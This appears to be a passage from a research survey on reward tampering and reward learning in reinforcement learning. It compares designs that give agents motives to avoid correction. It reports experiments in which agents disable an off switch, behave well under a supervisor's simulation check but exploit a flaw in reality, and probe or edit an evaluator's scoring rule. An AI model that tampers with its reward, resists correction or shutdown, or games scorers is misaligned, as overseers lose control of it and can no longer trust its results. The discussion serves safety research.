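In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it must hear her say it before its reward function changes. It wastes four moves visiting her. Going straight to the money would have been better according to both reward functions, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

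The second row shows the agent avoiding information. It knows that either parent would say "doctor", but half the weight stays on banking until it asks, so it takes the money and counts half of the 10.

In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. That would be harmless if the parents always agreed, but when they disagree, the agent ends up with the wrong object and a true value of −0.3.

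The experiments confirm that the predicted pathologies are the best policies in a very small problem, with only 36 combinations of position and belief. The experiment defines the mother's answer as correct, and the counterfactual agent follows her by design, so the results don't show that this agent is better at finding out what people want. The method protects whatever source the designer chooses, including a bad one. For example, if the father's answer were correct in the third row, the standard agent would get 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25.

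### Three remedies for reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues compare this counterfactual design with two others. The first is direct learning, used in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent tries to maximise the reward function its user intends and treats everything the user provides as evidence about that function. The second is current-reward-function optimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent judges predicted outcomes by its present reward function, even if it expects to have a different one by the time they occur.

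An agent that judges the future by its present reward function can predict its own later actions in different ways. It could anticipate that a new reward function will make it act differently, or it could plan as if it will always follow the present one.

In an example that illustrates the designs, an agent should bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. Its reward function initially rewards rocks instead, by mistake. The user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles.

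| Design | What the best policy does | Motive it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximisation | Makes both objects rewarding, then collects both | Change the reward function |
| Current reward function, anticipating later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Preserve the reward function |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds | None |
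| Direct learning | Visits the user first, then gathers diamonds | Make the user's data more informative |
| Counterfactual learning | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | Learn what the correction would have been |

The household robot shows how strong these motives are. Suppose again that its reward function is set to cooking, and that the owner is equally likely to answer "cooking" or "washing" if the robot asks.

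| Design | Expected reward if it asks | Expected reward if it doesn't | Most it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer sets the reward function | 7 | 10 | 3 to avoid asking |
| Current reward function, anticipating later changes | 5 | 10 | 5 to avoid asking |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| Direct or counterfactual learning | 7 | 5 | 2 to ask |

A robot that anticipates the change has the strongest reason to avoid her, because it expects to end up washing half the time, and washing is worth nothing by its present standard. A robot that ignores the change plans as if it will cook no matter what she says, so it has no reason to seek her out or avoid her. It will still wash if she tells it to.

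Only the two learning designs give the robot a reason to learn what she thinks. In the last row, we assume that she answers honestly and gives the same answer she would have given under the default policy. If the counterfactual robot could already predict that answer, it would gain nothing by asking.

### What each remedy assumes

These results depend on the absence of certain arrows from the diagrams. For current-reward-function optimisation, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other people can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. They also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function's settings. For an agent that anticipates changes to its reward function, they further assume that the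 reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction.

An agent that ignores changes can also waste effort. It might carry rocks to the goal area for several steps, pass the user, and then have to remove the rocks to make room for diamonds. A learning agent can plan for several possible reward functions and may avoid side effects that later prove undesirable. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between anticipating and ignoring changes depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

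Direct learning requires a model of how the user's data relate to what she wants. The designer has to specify this model because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't check the model against experience. If the model treats every answer as honest, a robot that has pressured the owner into saying "cooking" will believe her. If it treats too many answers as unreliable, the robot may dismiss a correct one as uninformative.

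Counterfactual learning avoids that problem if the agent can learn how the user would respond under the default policy. But the agent can ignore a correction that the user makes only because of something the agent did. Suppose the robot floods the kitchen and the owner tells it to stop cooking and wash the floor. Under the default policy, the kitchen would not have flooded and the owner would not have given that instruction, so the robot may keep cooking. Both kinds of learning can also take a lot of computation.

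Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Uninfluenceable learning therefore requires the designer to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, assume that the agent can influence all its feedback. Their method asks for a person's approval of actions chosen separately from the one the agent takes, so the agent can't get an action approved by using that same action to corrupt the feedback. They show that this removes the incentive to tamper for what they call a natural class of corruptions, so the protection again depends on an assumption about how the feedback can go wrong.

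### Making the agent indifferent

Designers can also adjust the rewards so that the agent gains nothing by influencing an event. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert. At the door, its job is to give wristbands to people old enough to drink, and humans afterwards check the ID of 1% of those who get one. Later it works at the bar, where it earns reward for serving people with wristbands. It therefore gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks.

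One solution is to reward the robot for serving people who would have received a wristband if it had always checked their ID. This is the counterfactual method again, and evidence of each person's age is still useful to the robot. Another solution is to base the drinks reward on the people whose ID a human has checked. The robot can't tell in advance who they will be, so it has to treat everyone as if a human might check their ID.

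A third solution is to give the robot a compensatory reward when it moves from the door to the bar. This compensation equals the reward it could still have expected under its old reward function minus the reward it can expect under the new one. Handing out extra wristbands raises the robot's expected reward at the bar but lowers the compensation by the same amount, so it has no reason to hand them out.

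The same compensation would make the household robot willing to ask about its task. If the owner says "washing", the robot loses 10 and gains 4, so it receives 6 in compensation. It then expects 10 whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to avoid her. Without compensation, it would give up as much as 3 to do so. But compensation also removes any motive to learn what the task is, so someone else has to make sure that the robot receives the answer.

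### When a motive to learn does harm

Agents that use direct or counterfactual learning still have a motive to learn about their user's preferences. Everitt and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous, since an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn more. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the agent from choosing which preferences it will discover, but doesn't limit the methods it uses to discover them.

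The household robot would give up at most 2 for an answer about one day's task. If the owner's wish stays the same for 100 days and the robot gets no other feedback, the answer is worth 200. A robot whose reward function covers only cooking and washing would wake her at night or follow her from room to room to get that answer. If the reward function also counted her comfort, the robot would weigh her comfort against the 200. But it might still be uncertain how much she minds being disturbed, and questioning her is one way to find out.

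Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the design that ignores later changes. The robot would learn about the owner's wishes and plan for them, but would ignore the possibility of someone changing the learning process. If its questions became a problem, the owner could replace that process with one that always returns the robot's current reward function, and the robot would then have no reason to ask. It would have no reason to resist this change, but it would also have no reason to make sure she could still make it, so the designers would have to protect her access some other way.

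## Comparing the predictions with trained agents

The household robot always has its best policy because we calculate it. A trained agent gets its policy from a learning algorithm, which adjusts the policy after each experience according to an update rule. The algorithm responds only to the effects that this rule takes into account. A diagram can therefore correctly show that an observation is valuable even though the trained agent ignores it, and two algorithms can produce opposite behaviour in the same environment.

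### Four algorithms under a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested agents whose actions a supervisor or an accident could override. One of their algorithms, an evolution strategy, tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward. The others keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards

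R + γ · Q(S′, A′)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a weight on later rewards, S′ is the next state and A′ is the next action. Q-learning and the two versions of an algorithm called SARSA differ in which action they use for A′:

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Overrides it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimate | None |
| Virtual SARSA | The action the policy selects | None |
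| Empirical SARSA | The action that actually takes place | Later ones, but not those of the current action |
| Evolution strategy | None, because it compares total rewards | All |

Without overrides, all four aim for the same policy. To see how they differ with overrides, Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. The environment randomly reverses this choice 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. Before a real task, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

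Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column follows from the payoffs:

| Algorithm | Chosen place | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit (aborted) | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

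An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would receive an expected reward of 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA began training with roughly that policy and then learned a worse one. Only the evolution strategy found the policy that maximises reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual SARSA may still be preferable, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

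They found the same division in two gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent permanently unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but 90% of its later actions are then random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Each algorithm got one of the two problems right, because it either took overrides into account or did not. (Some virtual SARSA runs switched back and forth in the off-switch problem, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable training.)

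A fifth algorithm, REINFORCE, fits none of these patterns. It is a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. In a test with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE ended with an expected reward of −0.54 and Q-learning with −0.46, although choosing at random would have earned 0. The evolution strategy earned 0.55. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE to future work. This gap matters because much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models uses policy gradients.

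### When an update rule gives credit for information

None of those agents could choose to observe its reward, but the same reasoning applies to observations. The update rule credits an action for the information it provides only if that information is part of the next state, S′. Consider Q-learning trained on many fresh copies of the two-round problem, where trying the unknown option first was worth 1.04 and playing safe was worth 1. It can learn those two values if the state includes the first result. If the state records only the round number, Q-learning estimates the value of trying the unknown option first as 0.92, so the agent plays safe twice.

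Agents usually learn in a single environment, and the state rarely includes everything they have learned, so the designer has to add exploration, for example by making some actions random or giving a bonus for unfamiliar ones. An agent trained this way may gather useful information without estimating what it is worth.

### Deciding how often to pay for an observation

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that choose an action at each step and decide whether seeing the resulting reward is worth a fixed penalty. The agent receives the reward even if it doesn't see it.

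The comparison begins with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. The best strategy is to pay for observations for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips an observation knows no more in the next round and has fewer rounds left in which to use information, so if the fee wasn't worth paying before, it isn't worth paying later.

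The fee also makes bandit problems harder. An ordinary agent that tries two nearly equal arms loses little reward while it learns which is better, but when each observation has a fee, the agent loses that fee every time it observes a reward. In the worst case, its total loss over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For 10,000 rounds, these terms are about 464 and 100.

Dynamic programming can find the best strategy when rewards are 0 or 1, but the number of possible states of knowledge grows as n^(2K) for K arms and n rounds, reaching about 10^48 with six arms and 10,000 rounds. A simpler method would value one observation at a time, but a single result rarely changes which arm looks best. The agent would then assign no value to another observation and stop too early. The household robot could also stop too early if two weak answers are valuable only together.

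Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb for when to pay the fee. The agent estimates how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best, then multiplies that number by the fee. The agent pays the fee if the result is less than a set multiple of the reward it expects to lose by committing to the best arm now.

This rule was tested over 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50, in a setting where no single reward exceeded 1. The alternatives were a method that estimates the value of several observations together, one that pays the fee with probability 1/t in round t, and one that stops paying once a standard bandit algorithm has settled on an arm. The new rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across the two fees. Two of the alternatives did not depend on the size of the fee, and they sometimes did poorly.

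Krueger and colleagues then tested agents that move between states, using fees of 1 and 10 for observing a reward and 4,096 episodes. One method compares the policy of an agent that knows a particular reward with the policy of one that doesn't. It observes that reward more often when the difference is large, many episodes remain or the fee is low.

This method did well in a corridor that forks at the end. The agent has to walk down the corridor, so seeing the rewards there can't improve its decisions. Those observations also fail the graphical test, provided that the corridor rewards provide no evidence about the rewards at the fork. In a straight chain of ten states, however, the method made too many observations and did worse than one that chose the number of observations by simulation. An agent that never observed rewards did remarkably well in the chain when the fee was high. Krueger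 and colleagues caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

A follow-up paper, *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018), relates the problem to Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes, in which the state includes the agent's beliefs. The value of an action can then reflect how it changes what the agent knows.

### When the agent must find a way to see its reward

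Charging an agent a fee for each observation is a special case of the setting in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024), where a monitor with its own states, actions and costs controls which rewards the agent sees. In one example, a household robot sees rewards only when its owner is home or a working sensor is nearby, so it may have to plan several steps ahead to get feedback. Parisi and colleagues stress that the robot shouldn't treat missing feedback as a sign that all behaviour is equally good, or damage sensors to avoid bad feedback.

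Many algorithms explore through optimism, assuming that unfamiliar actions give high rewards until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* shows how this fails in a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large one far away. If the agent sees its rewards, it collects the small coin, learns that it is worth less than expected and tries the other. But if it sees rewards only after pressing a button that carries a penalty, it collects the small coin without seeing the reward, and its estimate of the coin's value stays high. Both coins still look equally good, so it keeps returning to the closer one. Pressing the button appears to add a penalty without leading to anything better.

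The unknown option from the two-round problem shows how much reward this can lose. Suppose there are ten rounds and each look at a result subtracts 0.05 from the total reward. An agent that optimistically assumes success until it sees a failure has no reason to look, so it would take the unknown option every time and earn 4.2 on average. Always playing safe earns 5. Taking the unknown option once, looking at the result and using it to choose for the other nine rounds earns 5.95.

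*Beyond Optimism* separates exploring from pursuing reward. Its agent tracks how often it has tried each action in each state, and occasionally heads for the least-tried combination. It learns how to get there from its movements alone, so hidden rewards can't distort its exploration.

The experiments used several small environments with coins worth 1 and 0.1, and five monitors. One monitor hid nonzero rewards half the time at random. The others gave a penalty of 0.2 for monitoring and required the agent to ask, press a button, find an available expert or complete a sequence of actions. The paper compared the new method with five others, including optimism, random exploration and bonuses for rarely visited states, over 100 runs each. Only the new method learned the best policy in most runs for every environment and monitor. Optimism worked best when the environment was deterministic and all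 rewards were visible, but it failed even with the monitor that hid rewards at random.

However, the successful agent presses the button because it has rarely done so, whether or not the information makes pressing worthwhile. It would explore a monitor the same way even if the monitor revealed nothing useful.

### Rewards that nobody ever shows

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. Kazemipour and colleagues explain why a common form of optimism never fades for these rewards. It adds a bonus of β/√N to the estimated reward, where β is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has seen that reward. The bonus shrinks as N grows, but if the agent never sees the reward, N stays the same and the agent keeps returning for information it can't get.

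Their algorithm instead assumes that a reward it has never seen is as low as possible. This alone would discourage the agent from trying actions whose rewards are visible but rarely shown, so it devotes some episodes to looking for unseen rewards. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it uses

1 − e^(−β/n)

as an upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal it, with a separate constant β. If β is 3, the estimate is 0.95 after one failure, about 0.10 after 30 and 0.01 after 300. The agent gradually stops looking and avoids the action.

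Kazemipour and colleagues compared this algorithm with the one from *Beyond Optimism*. In one gridworld, a treasure chest gave a reward of 1, a snake gave a penalty of 10, and some squares gave a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. Monitoring carried a penalty of 0.2 per step and, in the harder version, showed the observable rewards only 5% of the time. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the squares with hidden penalties, while the older one kept visiting them. Across 48 benchmarks, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in five. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the monitor worked in the harder gridworld, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

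The gridworld favours pessimism because its hidden squares really are as bad as possible. If one of them had held a second treasure, the agent would have avoided it too. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the older algorithm would eventually learn to avoid the hidden penalties if it started with pessimistic reward estimates instead of random ones.

An agent may be able to infer a hidden reward from similar ones it has seen. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, a robot tends eight plants in a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. A neural network trained on the visible rewards predicts the hidden ones. Using these predictions led to near-optimal policies in some settings where an agent that treats each state separately could never learn which policy is best. Ignoring hidden rewards or counting them as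 zero could give worse policies.

The network can also generalise wrongly. For example, a robot that has seen rewards only for watering ordinary houseplants might overwater a cactus. To make the robot more cautious, the paper trains several reward models and optimises the policy for those that predict the worst results. But being cautious where predictions disagree does not by itself lead the robot to seek the missing feedback.

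### Agents that want to know how the scorer works

For language models, searching for information might mean reading a test file or asking how an evaluator judges answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies a related question, when models abandon a familiar action after it fails. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as a player who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded good outcomes, then made them switch more where switching improved outcomes and less where it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in the text the models first learned from, reinforcement learning made it even rarer.

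The same limit could apply to information about scoring. A model that almost never checks the scoring rule during training has little chance to learn that checking helps. Its failure to check would then not show that the information is worthless, just as the optimistic agent's failure to press the button didn't.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on agents that appeared to want to understand an evaluation's scorer. Such behaviour shows that an agent seeks the information in that setting, but not why. The agent might be trying to choose a better answer or change the score, or it might open every file out of habit.

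Suppose an agent can write a short program or a fast one. The scoring rule gives 10 to one and 0 to the other, and the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the rule favouring the short one. Reading the rule is worth 4, as learning the wanted task was to the household robot. Being able to change the rule so that any program gets 10 is also worth 4. An experimenter could vary the setting and see whether the agent still reads the file:

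| Change to the setting | Reads to choose a program | Reads to change the rule | Reads out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs earn 5 | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The agent can't edit the file | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Reading costs 5 | Stops | Stops | Continues |

These predictions assume that the agent knows about each change, believes it and responds optimally. An agent that suspects it could still edit the file has a reason to keep reading. A trained agent might also read because doing so helped in earlier tasks, even if reading now loses more reward than it gains. We can therefore use the reward an agent gives up for information to measure the information's value only if we have independent evidence about the agent's beliefs and how well it plans.

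An agent that reads the rule to choose a better program may be trying to maximise its score, or it may care only about what its designers want, since the rule is also evidence of their wishes. An experimenter could separate the two aims by telling the agent that the rule contains a mistake and seeing whether it follows the rule or the designers' stated wishes.
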